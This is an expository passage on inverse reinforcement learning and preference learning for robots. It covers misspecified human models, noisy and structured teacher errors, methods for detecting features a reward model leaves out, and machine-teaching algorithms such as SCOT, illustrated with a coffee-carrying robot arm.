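| All four routes (totals 1, 2, 0 and 0) | 60% |

In the second row, the chosen route is closer to the laptop than any other route the robot considers, so the robot infers that the user wanted a route near the laptop. Including the worse route weakens this conclusion but doesn't reverse it.

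Freedman and colleagues tested this kind of error in four simulated grids containing lava. A simulated person picked the best demonstration from their own set of options, while the robot assumed a different set. The researchers then measured the regret relative to a robot that knew the person's real options:

| Who has the best route among their options | The robot's assumed set | Average regret |
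|---|---|---|
| Both | Smaller than the person's | 0.04 |
| Both | Larger than the person's | −0.04 |
| Both | Overlaps with the person's | −0.001 |
| Only the robot's assumed set | Larger than the person's | 0.23 |
| Only the robot's assumed set | Overlaps with the person's | 2.06 |

Negative regret means that the mistake happened to help. The first two rows cancel out because swapping the person's set with the robot's turns a case in one row into a case in the other, with the opposite regret. The median regret was zero in every row. The high average in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, with regret as high as 24.7, where the person's choice was the worst option in the robot's assumed set. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers err towards a large set.

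Most of the sets in these tests were random, but one test simulated a plausible human habit. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people often take "goal" to mean the end. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several, and assumed the person had rejected a lava-free route that ended elsewhere. The regret was 0.67.

### Simulated teachers

Researchers rarely know a person's true reward, so they often study errors with simulated teachers. B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark by Lee, Smith and colleagues, starts with a teacher that always picks the clip with the higher true reward, then makes it less reliable. One version gives wrong answers at a fixed rate, and another rates two clips as equal if their rewards are close.

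A short-sighted teacher gives more weight to the end of each clip. If each step counts 10% less than the one after it, a step 20 steps before the last has only 12% of the last step's weight. This teacher could prefer a run that begins above the laptop and ends smoothly to one that is careful throughout.

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) note in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that an error rate of just 10% led to poor performance in the B-Pref research. Noise can do this much harm because a robot usually asks about a new pair each time rather than repeating a question, and its reward network can learn the mistakes along with the correct answers.

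Li and colleagues replaced the fixed error rate with one that depends on what the clips contain, which they call feature-dependent noise:

P(picks A) = P\*(A) × (1 − N) + P\*(B) × N

P\* is the probability that an accurate teacher would pick a clip, and N is the probability of a mistake on this pair. In one version, N is higher when the two clips look alike. In another, N depends on how much the forces at the joints differ, because violent movements are hard to judge. In a third, called margin noise, the mistakes fall on the pairs whose clips get the closest scores from the robot's reward model. Hybrid versions combine margin noise with one of the others.

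They tested these teachers on RIME, a leading method for removing mistakes from preference data. RIME looks for answers that its reward model finds surprising. If the model gives the chosen clip a probability of 2%, the loss is 3.9, so RIME may treat the answer as a mistake and reverse it. A mistake on a pair that the model rates 50–50 has a loss of only 0.69, so it doesn't stand out. These are RIME's average scores when 30% of the answers were wrong:

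| Where the mistakes fall | Two-legged walker | Running robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Clips with different joint forces | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Margin noise | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Similar clips and margin noise | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Structured mistakes did more harm than random ones for two of the robots, but not for the walker. When only 10% of answers were wrong, structured mistakes led to lower scores in 20 of 24 combinations of robot and noise type. Each score is the average of five runs that varied widely, so any single difference is unreliable.

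Li and colleagues also compared RIME with PEBBLE and two related methods, SURF and RUNE, none of which try to remove mistakes. RIME came first in 6% of cases with the running robot, 37% with the walker and 44% with the four-legged robot. Four equally good methods would each come first 25% of the time, so RIME did worse than that only with the running robot. SURF was often the worst, possibly because it generates extra answers from its own reward model, which multiplies any errors. RUNE tended to be the most stable.

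Some structured mistakes do little damage. When a small vision-language model judged images of a cart balancing a pole, 46% of its answers were wrong, yet the robot still learned much of the task. When the same share of answers was wrong at random, the robot failed completely. The model mostly erred on similar images, where choosing the wrong one makes little difference. In a harder task, in which a robot arm had to push a ball into a goal, models of three sizes were wrong 30% to 46% of the time, and the robot did not learn to succeed with any of them.

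No people took part in these tests, and margin noise is an odd model of human error because people have no access to the robot's reward model. The results show that a method can cope with random mistakes and still fail on structured ones, but the tests did not measure how often real users make structured mistakes.

### Why behaviour alone can't separate goals from mistakes

A robot could try to learn a user's mistakes along with their reward. To do so, it has to split the user's behaviour into a reward and a planner, the rule that turns the reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour doesn't determine this split. For example, all of these users take the detour:

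| What the user wants | How the user plans |
|---|---|
| To keep coffee away from the laptop | Picks the best route |
| To have coffee near the laptop | Picks the worst route |
| Nothing in particular | Always goes around, from habit |

Watching the users in more rooms doesn't help, because the first two will behave identically in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that having the robot prefer the simplest explanation isn't enough either. The second explanation is almost as simple as the first, since it only reverses both the reward and the planner.

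Two scientific theories that always make the same predictions are equally useful for prediction. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with explanations of a person's preferences, which can predict the same behavior from the person but lead a robot to act differently. A robot that adopts the second explanation and plans competently will carry the coffee over the laptop.

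The robot therefore needs assumptions that it can't learn from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. The noisily rational model includes one, that β is positive. A negative β with the sign of every weight reversed would predict the same choices.

### How a small error in the model can grow

A robot can infer the wrong preferences even when its model of how people choose actions is roughly correct. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows which errors the standard models tolerate, assuming unlimited data, and finds that a model that assumes perfect rationality tolerates none.

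The noisily rational model does better because the robot still ranks all policies correctly if only β is wrong. It also finds the best policy as long as the person takes the best actions more often than any others, whatever the exact probabilities. This condition covers a tired user who becomes careless but still favours the best route, but not one who consistently overlooks the laptop.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about how actions affect the world. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate proved that even a small error of this kind can lead to dissimilar policies, contrary to what they had expected in 2023. They measured the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. Unrelated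 rewards typically differ by 0.5, and no standard model can guarantee a smaller difference than that, however small the error in the discount factor.

An adaptation of their example shows why. The arm can go straight over the laptop for a reward of 1, or take a detour in two legs. The user's discount factor is 0.89, but the robot assumes 0.9:

| | First leg | Second leg | Detour's return at 0.9 | Detour's return at 0.89 |
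|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.78 |
| Reward B | −90 | 102 | 1.8 | 0.78 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour is worth 1.8 under both rewards, so the robot can't tell them apart. At 0.89, the detour is still better under reward A, but the straight line is better under reward B. If the user's discount factor is 0.89 and their true reward is A, a robot that settles on B will rank the routes wrongly. Estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, so a designer can easily be off by far more than 0.01.

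A wrong belief about movement can also mislead the robot. Suppose a person thinks a move to the right is equally likely to go straight, diagonally up or diagonally down. Under that belief, a reward of 1 for each outcome has the same average as a reward of −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. But if moves to the right always go straight, the first reward encourages them and the second discourages them.

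These are worst-case results, because a model fails Skalse and Abate's test if even one pair of rewards goes wrong. Reward B, with its huge penalty followed by a huge bonus, is also a strange way to describe a coffee delivery.

### When better models of people help

Hong and colleagues began with a similar worst case. For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, they constructed a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the robot expects but whose true reward is far from the one the robot infers. This person's behavior differs from the robot's model only in tiny regions around the demonstrated actions. Real people are unlikely to have biases that match the data so precisely.

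They then proved a more encouraging result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

The model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's actual choices and the model's predictions, averaged over the situations the person meets. Halving this error also halves the upper bound on the squared error in the reward.

The result requires that only one reward fits the data best. It also requires strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if raising a reward weight makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. The constant c measures how strongly this second condition holds. The condition can fail even in simple tasks. In one grid of nine cells, moving up is best when the weight is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

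For a wrong discount factor, the error in the model is at most proportional to

|γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

so mistakes matter more when people look far ahead. Confusing 0.99 with 0.98 gives a limit 55 times as high as confusing 0.90 with 0.89.

Simulations with short-sighted and overconfident people agreed with the theory, as did a test based on the ten moon-lander players. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the players, then gave the robot a series of models that ranged from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the robot inferred the position of the pad. But the robot had only one number to learn, and the series of models moved directly towards the policy that had generated the data. A researcher who corrects one human bias but misses another may not bring the model closer to how people actually behave.

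### When irrationality is informative

If the robot knows how a person errs, it can learn more from the errors than from perfect behaviour. Suppose one user values the detour 1 point above the straight line and another values it 3 points above. If both are perfectly rational, they take the detour every time, and the robot can't tell them apart. If both are noisily rational with β = 1, the first takes the detour 73% of the time and the second 95%, so over 100 choices the robot can tell how strongly each prefers it. This would help the robot decide whether a much longer detour is worthwhile.

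Chan and colleagues proved a general version of this result, in which the robot can learn nothing about the size of the reward from a rational person's behaviour but can learn it exactly from a noisily rational person's. To do so, the robot must know β, because choices alone reveal only the product of β and the reward.

Short-sighted planning can also help a robot infer what a person wants. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into a lane between two slower cars, with four possible weights on keeping up speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so the robot learned only 0.01 bits about it, out of a possible 2. A driver who planned three steps ahead drove off the road to overtake when the weight was high, and the robot learned 1 bit.

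They also simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality in 20 small random tasks. For seven of the eight, the robot learned more from at least one setting of the irrationality than from perfect rationality. The exception was a model of how people perceive gains and losses. The researchers varied the settings widely and compared the best ones, so this doesn't mean that a typical human bias helps.

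The benefit disappears if the robot has the wrong model of the person. When it treated people with other biases as noisily rational, its conclusions were sometimes worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. In many cases, the robot did much better if it knew the type of bias, even if it was wrong about how strong the bias was.

### Which assumptions make the difference

These results are compatible because they assume the robot starts with different information. Armstrong and Mindermann's robot has no information about how people plan, so it can't rule out someone who always picks the worst route. In Chan and colleagues' best cases, the robot has an exact model of how the person plans. Their result shows how much such a model helps, but the robot can't learn it from behaviour alone.

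Skalse and Abate consider a robot with a slightly wrong discount factor, as do Hong and colleagues, but the two papers differ in which rewards the robot can consider. Skalse and Abate allow any reward, including one with a penalty of 90 followed by a bonus of 102. Hong and colleagues assume a single best answer and average the error over many possible sets of data. In their grid tests, the only unknown was the reward for reaching the goal, which lay between 1 and 4, so the robot could never arrive at anything like reward B. Skalse and Abate object that several rewards fit the data equally well in most real cases, and that nobody has established how often log-concavity holds. They also point out that two numerically close rewards can rank policies in opposite orders.

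A coffee-carrying arm with four features and limited weights is closer to the conditions of Hong and colleagues, while a neural network that can assign almost any reward to a camera image is closer to those of Skalse and Abate. Designers can therefore make the inference more stable by restricting the rewards the robot considers, but only if the user's true reward is still among them. If the user cares about something the feature list leaves out, the robot can't learn it, even with a perfect model of the user's mistakes.

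## How a robot finds and fills gaps in what it was taught

A robot may still be able to detect that its feature list leaves out something the user cares about. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues had a robot check whether any reward it could represent explained what the person did.

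Most methods fix β in advance, so the robot has to attribute whatever the person does to some reward. If the robot estimates β along with the reward weights, it can also find that the person's behaviour looks random under every reward it can represent. A low β then means that the robot's rewards explain the behaviour poorly, even if the person is acting perfectly by their own standard.

### Noticing that no reward fits

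Suppose the robot has only one feature, closeness to the laptop, and three routes have totals of 0, 0.5 and 2 for that feature. The feature's weight is either −1 or +1 and β is either 0 or 5, with all four combinations equally likely at first. The user takes the second route because the first would bring hot coffee too close to their body.

A robot that assumes β = 5 now assigns a 99% probability to the weight being −1, although the user wasn't thinking about the laptop. A robot that also estimates β assigns only a 55% probability to −1, because it now assigns a 90% probability to β being 0. It can then stop and ask, or carry on with the weights it had before.

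Bobu and colleagues tested this with twelve people who guided a seven-jointed arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features were efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to assign high probability to the right weights. When they tried to avoid their own body, which wasn't one of the robot's features, the robot assigned about equal probability to all the weights and estimated a very low β.

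The check failed when a listed feature happened to fit the routes. With the person in a different position, some routes that avoided their body also stayed well away from the laptop, and the robot became confident that the laptop was the reason.

With corrections, the robot has to respond during the push, so Bobu and colleagues used a quicker estimate. It compares the user's push u with u\*, the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

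β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u\*|²))

Here k is the number of joints and λ is the penalty on effort. Suppose a robot has seven joints, its model includes only the cup's height, and λ is 0.1. If the user lowers the cup with a push of size 4 when 3 would have been enough, β is 7 / (0.2 × 7) = 5. If they straighten the cup with a push of size 10, which happens to lower it by the same amount, β is 7 / (0.2 × 91) = 0.38, because the push is a very inefficient way to lower the cup.

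The robot uses β and recorded pushes whose purpose the researchers knew to estimate the probability p that a known feature explains the push. It then multiplies the usual update by p, so if p is 0.1, the weights change a tenth as much. A low p helps keep the robot from drawing a false conclusion from the push, but doesn't teach it what the push meant. In a study with 12 people, scaling the updates this way lowered regret when people corrected a feature the robot didn't know about, and made no significant difference when the robot did know about it. Participants noticed less unwanted learning, but they didn't rate the robot as better at understanding how they wanted the task done.

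### A separate β for each feature

A single β also can't describe a user who handles one feature carefully and neglects another. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, therefore give each feature its own:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + …)

If β is zero for the laptop, a laptop weight of −1 and one of −100 predict the same demonstrations, so the robot can't learn the weight from them. The laptop is then an underspecified feature. The method for finding such features, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), relies on the idea that a feature varies little across demonstrations if the user attends to it, and varies widely if they don't. Here are four demonstrations of the coffee task:

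| Feature | Values | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Cup tilt | 1, 2, 1 and 2 degrees | 0.33 |
| Distance to the laptop | 8, 30, 15 and 42 cm | 232 |

The robot can't interpret these variances on their own. In metres, the laptop variance would be 0.023, which is less than the tilt variance. Changing the units isn't enough, because the robot also needs to know how much each feature varies when users don't pay attention to it. If the gripper never let the cup tilt by more than 2 degrees, a careless user could also produce a tilt variance of 0.33. If careless users typically produced a laptop variance of 900, a variance of 232 would suggest some care.

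Merker and colleagues get this information by simulating demonstrators who attend to every possible combination of features. They repeatedly draw ten demonstrations from each simulated demonstrator and calculate the variances. This gives two reference distributions for each feature, one for demonstrators who attended to it and one for those who didn't.

Suppose a laptop variance near 232 is nine times as common among demonstrators who neglected the laptop as among those who attended to it, and a tilt variance near 0.33 is nine times as common among those who attended to tilt as among those who neglected it. If all four combinations were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the user neglected only the laptop is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Each added feature doubles the number of combinations, from 16 for four features to 256 for eight. A language model therefore first removes features that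 a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task.

The test can't detect a consistent mistake. If a user can't see the laptop and passes 5 cm from it every time, the distance has a low variance, so the robot concludes that the user chose it.

### Neglect or indifference

A high variance may mean that the user cares about the laptop but was too busy keeping the cup level to show it, or that they don't care about the laptop at all. The formula contains only the product of β and the weight, which is close to zero in both cases. More demonstrations of the same kind won't distinguish them, so the robot has to ask the user.

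ASQ has the robot say that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop and request new demonstrations that focus on it. The robot then fits one set of weights to all the demonstrations, with a high β for the laptop only in the new ones and for the other features only in the old ones. If the distance to the laptop still varies when the user is concentrating on it, the robot can conclude that the laptop weight is near zero.

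A simulated robot arm received ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then up to five targeted demonstrations. When one feature was missing, ASQ learned a better reward than a method that requested demonstrations of randomly chosen features, and it came close to a version that was told which feature was missing. When two were missing, its advantage depended on which two. The simulated users ignored features exactly as the reference distributions assume, so it would be harder to identify the features that real users neglect.

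Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a real Franka arm carrying a mug. The robot made its request in three ways, and the researchers measured how the new demonstrations changed the quality of the learned reward, on a scale where the gap between the worst and best available trajectories is 1:

| What the robot did before asking | Average change |
|---|---|
| Gave no further information | −0.018 |
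| Showed the route it would take | −0.016 |
| Named the feature it was uncertain about | +0.021 |

Only naming the feature helped, and the small gain depended on using separate βs for old and new demonstrations. Without separate βs, the demonstrations people gave after hearing the feature's name made the reward worse (−0.017). With separate βs in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Naming the feature may therefore help mainly by letting the robot assume what the person was concentrating on.

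The request for "distance to the laptop" was also ambiguous. Some people kept as far away as possible, while others demonstrated a safe working distance and ended up closer than before. Workload was about the same in all three conditions. Five people preferred the robot to name the feature, five preferred it to show its route, and two preferred neither.

The robot always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether it could identify that feature on its own. The study also didn't test whether the robot could tell when a person doesn't care about a feature, because the researchers had told participants to care about all four.

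### Comparisons in place of new demonstrations

With ASQ, the robot asks for another demonstration from someone who has already struggled to give one. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues keep ASQ's diagnosis but have the robot ask for comparisons instead.

A robot that starts from flawed demonstrations may be confidently wrong about a neglected feature, and it then has to spend its first questions undoing the mistake. The new method edits the robot's beliefs before it asks anything. It summarizes the belief about each weight as a bell curve, with a mean and a standard deviation, and treats three groups of features differently. For example:

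| Feature | Diagnosis | Weight after the demonstrations | Weight after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup tilt | Attended to | −0.8 ± 0.1 | −0.8 ± 0.1 |
| Closeness to the laptop | Neglected | +0.3 ± 0.1 | Any value equally likely |
| Closeness to an apple | Irrelevant | −0.2 ± 0.1 | 0 ± 0.105 |

The robot keeps what it learned about tilt and discards its belief about the laptop. It also moves the weight it gives the apple towards zero, and moves it further the more often the language model labels the apple irrelevant. The figure of 0.105 assumes that the model did so in nine out of ten queries. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the laptop, so choosing questions by information gain automatically produces pairs of routes that differ in their distance from the laptop.

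Merker and colleagues tested this in 20 cases, covering every choice of one or two neglected features out of four in each of two simulated tasks. Compared with standard comparison learning, the edited prior improved the learned behaviour by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in a task where the robot arm carried a sharp utensil and the demonstrations had neglected both its distance from a person and whether it pointed at them. Editing only the irrelevant features helped less, so much of the gain came from discarding misleading beliefs about the neglected ones.

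If the robot wrongly decides that the user neglected tilt, it throws away a good estimate and behaves worse until the answers replace it.

In the second part of the method, the robot explains its questions by naming the neglected feature and asking the user to focus on it. When it interprets the answer, it sets β to zero for every other feature. A choice between a tilted route far from the laptop and a level one close to it therefore provides evidence only about the laptop, not about how much tilt the user would accept to avoid it.

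In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but performance later declined. The robot limits the length of the whole weight vector to 1, so as the laptop weight grows, the others must shrink. For instance, if the laptop weight reaches −0.9, the tilt weight can't go below −0.44. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the user's focus as the robot learns, but they haven't tested this.

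In a study where 12 people answered ten questions per task, the edited prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and the combination worked best. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and cut workload from about 25 to 17 out of 100, but participants didn't clearly prefer having them. One said they liked balancing the features themselves. As in the ASQ study, the researchers gave the robot the correct diagnosis. They also simulated the initial demonstrations, so nobody has yet tested the whole process, from a real person neglecting a feature to the robot correcting for it.

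### Filtering suspect answers

Other methods look for individual answers that the robot shouldn't trust. RIME, the filter that struggled with structured mistakes in the tests by Li and colleagues, compares each answer with the prediction of its current reward model. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, set two thresholds on −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's answer:

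lower threshold = −ln ρ + 0.5ρ + c × s

upper threshold = 3 ln 10 = 6.9

Here ρ is the largest loss among the answers that RIME used unchanged in the last update, s measures how much the values of −ln P vary, and c falls from 3 to 1 during training. If ρ is 0.2 and s is 0.5, the lower threshold is 2.2 when c reaches 1. RIME uses answers unchanged if the model gave them a probability above 11%, reverses those below 0.1%, and leaves out the rest. At the start of training, when c is 3 and the model is less reliable, RIME uses all answers above 4% unchanged.

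A bad model would discard correct answers and train on incorrect ones. Before asking the first question, RIME therefore trains the model to predict the exploration reward that PEBBLE uses, so that the model doesn't start from random values.

When the answers contained simulated random mistakes, RIME usually did much better than PEBBLE. Averaged over five error rates, a robot arm trained with RIME pressed a button successfully 86% of the time, compared with 50% for PEBBLE, though the two methods did equally well at teaching a simulated robot to run. Even with filtering, more data is needed when more answers are wrong. With 10,000 answers, success at pressing the button fell from 99.9% to 39% as the error rate rose from 10% to 30%. Doubling the number of answers at the 30% error rate raised success to 80%.

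Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a hopping robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers conflicted with an expert's hand-written reward, but RIME still learned repeated backflips from 100 answers and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

However, people can disagree with a benchmark without making a mistake. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that people's answers contradicted the benchmark's reward 60% of the time in one dataset for a simulated robot hand, and 55% in another. Random answers would contradict it only about half the time, so some of these people may have been judging by a different standard, though the paper treats the disagreement as noise. A filter based on the model's predictions could remove the answers that reveal such a standard.

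The filter is also hard to predict. Li and colleagues designed mistakes to get past it by placing them where the model already leaned towards the wrong answer. At a 30% error rate, a four-legged robot scored 313 with random mistakes but only 85 with the designed ones, while a two-legged walker's score rose from 363 with random mistakes to 550 with the designed ones.

### Estimating each teacher's skill

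A robot taught by several people can compare their skill. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that estimates how skilled each person is in each situation, without anyone rating them. A robot could then copy one person's way of lifting the cup and another's way of passing the laptop. The method beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average, and the learned policy could outperform the best demonstrator. However, the method copies actions and doesn't learn a reward.

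Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, extended the idea to rewards. They assume that demonstrator i acts on the weights w + εᵢ, where w is the true reward that everyone shares and εᵢ is that person's bias. Each person also has their own βᵢ. The shared weights change in the direction

Σ βᵢ × (features in person i's demonstrations − features the model expects from person i)

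Suppose one person keeps farther from the laptop than the model predicts, a gap of +1, and another keeps closer, a gap of −1. If their βs are 2 and 0.5, the weighted total is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the robot learns to keep farther away. Ordinary IRL would weight both people equally, so the gaps would cancel and the robot would learn nothing from them.

The demonstrations determine only the sum w + εᵢ, where w is the true shared weight and εᵢ is person i's bias. If three people act on laptop weights of −3, −3 and −1, the true weight could be −3 with one biased person, or −1 with two. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the best-fitting shared reward isn't unique. If everyone makes the same mistake, the robot can't recognize it by comparing their demonstrations. If one person wants something different, the model treats the difference as a bias.

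### When the feature list is incomplete

A robot using ASQ or its successor can ask only about features on its list. Suppose the user swerves to avoid a phone, which isn't on the list. The swerves make the distance to the laptop vary, so the robot may conclude that the user neglected the laptop and ask about that. The user's honest answer makes the robot confident about the laptop, but it still carries coffee over the phone. The experiments by Merker and colleagues couldn't reveal this problem because every feature that mattered was on the list.

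The language model can also remove a feature that matters. Its instructions were to call a feature irrelevant if its effect on the task was unclear, which works against users with unusual preferences. If someone wants the arm to avoid a family heirloom that looks like an ordinary bowl, ASQ may drop the bowl. The newer method only pulls the bowl's weight towards zero, so ordinary comparisons could still correct it. But once the robot tells the user to focus on the laptop, it sets β to zero for the bowl, and the user's answers can no longer change that weight.

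Methods that estimate how reliable a teacher is can treat the effects of a missing feature as human error. If a reward model has no information about the phone, RIME may discard or reverse the answers the user gave to protect it. Beliaev and Pedarsani's method could give a low β to everyone who goes around the phone.

The check by Bobu and colleagues is the only one of these methods designed to detect that something is missing, and it works best when the list of features is short. A longer list, or a neural network, is more likely to include what the user cares about, but also more likely to contain a reward that fits a demonstration by coincidence, as the laptop did when people were avoiding their own bodies. The robot then needs many varied demonstrations before it can tell that no single reward explains them all. Even then, β doesn't show what is missing, or whether the problem is the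 features or the noisily rational model. The user may have to name the phone, and the robot needs a way to add it to the list, such as FLEX.

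## Machine teaching: choosing the best examples to convey a reward

A robot can learn the wrong reward even from a user who makes no mistakes, if the examples aren't informative enough. In machine teaching, the teacher already knows the reward and looks for the set of examples that is smallest or easiest to provide and from which a given learner will learn it.

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) uses a learner that has to find a threshold to illustrate how a teacher can reduce the number of examples needed. Suppose the robot must learn how close the cup may come to the laptop. The limit lies between 0 and 1 metre, and the robot must find it to within a millimetre. Each example is a distance with the label "fine" or "too close". With random distances, the robot needs about 1,000 examples. If it chooses each distance itself and halves the remaining range each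 time, it needs about 10. A teacher who knows that the limit is 34.2 cm needs only two examples, 34.15 cm labelled "too close" and 34.25 cm labelled "fine".

Examples are useful because most users can't write down the reward weights directly. The theory also shows the minimum number of examples a task requires, which researchers can use as a standard for judging methods in which the robot chooses its own questions.

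### The teaching problem

Brown and Niekum state the problem for IRL as follows:

minimize TeachingCost(D)

subject to Loss(w\*, ŵ) ≤ ε, where ŵ = IRL(D)

D is the set of demonstrations, w\* the true weights, and ŵ the weights that the learner infers from D. The cost is usually the number of demonstrations or of single steps, though a teacher could count dangerous demonstrations as more expensive. The loss is the learner's regret:

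Loss = w\* · (μ\* − μ̂)

where μ\* and μ̂ are the expected feature totals of the best policy and the learned one. In the six-cell world, a robot that started at the top right and had seen only the weaker demonstration could have a regret of 0.41. That would be acceptable with ε at 0.5, but with ε at 0.1 the teacher would have to demonstrate the detour.

The teaching dimension is the smallest number of examples needed to rule out every candidate except the target. Since no set of demonstrations can single out one reward function, Brown and Niekum require only that the remaining rewards lie in the behavioural equivalence class of the teacher's policy. By this standard, the six-cell world has a teaching dimension of 1, because the detour alone is enough.

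Finding the smallest set by trial and error is impractical. Thirty candidate demonstrations can form more than a billion sets, and the teacher would have to solve an IRL problem for each.

### Set Cover Optimal Teaching

Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), avoids this search by working with the inequalities that demonstrations place on the weights. It has five steps:

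1. Find the best policy for the true reward. This is the only reinforcement learning problem the algorithm has to solve.
2. Calculate the expected feature totals for each action in each state, and write down every inequality that makes the policy optimal.
3. Remove the redundant inequalities. The algorithm leaves out one at a time and uses linear programming to check whether the others already imply it.
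4. Generate demonstrations from every possible starting state, and list which of the remaining inequalities each one conveys.
5. Pick the demonstration that conveys the most inequalities not yet covered, and repeat until none are left.

Suppose step 3 leaves five constraints, a to e, and step 4 produces four demonstrations:

| Demonstration | Constraints it conveys | New in round 1 | New in round 2 |
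|---|---|---|---|
| First | a, b, c | 3 | Already chosen |
| Second | c, d | 2 | 1 |
| Third | d, e | 2 | 2 |
| Fourth | b, e | 2 | 1 |

The algorithm picks the first demonstration and then the third, which together convey all five constraints. No single demonstration conveys all five, so two is the minimum.

This greedy choice doesn't always lead to the smallest set of demonstrations. If there are six constraints, a to f, and three demonstrations that convey {a, b, c}, {d, e, f} and {b, c, d, e}, the algorithm picks the last one first because it conveys four constraints. It then has to add both of the others to get a and f, so it uses three demonstrations when the first two would have been enough.

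The greedy choice has two guarantees. For a fixed number of demonstrations, it covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the number of constraints that the best set of that size covers. In the last example, its first two demonstrations cover five of the six constraints, or 83%. To cover all n constraints, the greedy choice may need up to 1 + ln n times the minimum number of demonstrations, which is about four times the minimum when n is 20. Brown and Niekum apply the 63% figure to this second case, where the logarithmic bound is the correct one.

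### Where a good demonstration starts

SCOT improves on an earlier algorithm from *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012). The earlier algorithm draws random weight vectors, counts how many are still consistent with the demonstrations, and then picks the next demonstration that reduces that count the most.

On small maps, Cakmak and Lopes's algorithm chose demonstrations that started where two routes were almost equally good. Suppose passing over the laptop is as bad for the user as 40 cm of extra travel. If the user takes a 5 cm detour, the robot learns only that passing over the laptop is at least as bad as 5 cm of extra travel. If they take a 38 cm detour but go straight over the laptop when the detour would be 42 cm, the robot knows the trade-off to within 4 cm. With demonstrations from random starting points, a learner needed about 16 times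 as many to do equally well in two of the four tasks tested, and about eight times as many in the other two.

However, the algorithm can stop too early. If the user demonstrates two equally good detours from the same place, one to the left and one to the right, the two detours must have exactly equal rewards. Almost no randomly drawn weights satisfy an exact equation, so the count falls to zero and the algorithm stops, even if the learner still has no information about the cup's tilt.

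Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random grids with 81 cells and eight features, using single steps as demonstrations:

| Method | Steps shown | Regret | Wrong actions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1 second |
| SCOT, keeping redundant constraints | 66.7 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12 seconds |
| Cakmak and Lopes, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 seconds |
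| Cakmak and Lopes, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 seconds |
| Random steps from the best policy | 17.7 | 0.015 | 10.1% | None |

SCOT was much faster and taught the policy almost perfectly, while the older algorithm ran for nearly three hours and still showed the learner too few steps. But random steps also did far better than the older algorithm, so much of the older algorithm's regret came from stopping too soon. Compared with about the same number of random steps, SCOT led to far fewer wrong actions but only slightly less regret, which suggests that most of the random learner's mistakes lost little reward.

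Brown and Niekum also used SCOT as a benchmark for robots that choose their own questions. On 100 random grids, asking about the states where the robot was least sure what to do ended up no better than asking at random. Asking about the states where the robot might lose the most reward came close to SCOT, which had the advantage of knowing the true reward.

### Teaching an unfamiliar learner

The best examples depend on how the learner learns. Zhu, Singla and colleagues describe a learner that estimates a weight from one example as xy / (x² + λ), where x is the feature, y is its score, and λ is a penalty that pulls the estimate towards zero. If the true weight, λ and x are all 1, an accurate score of 1 leads the learner to estimate 0.5, so the teacher has to exaggerate the score to 2. If the teacher assumes λ is 1 when it is actually 2, the exaggerated score leads the learner to estimate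 0.67 instead of 1.

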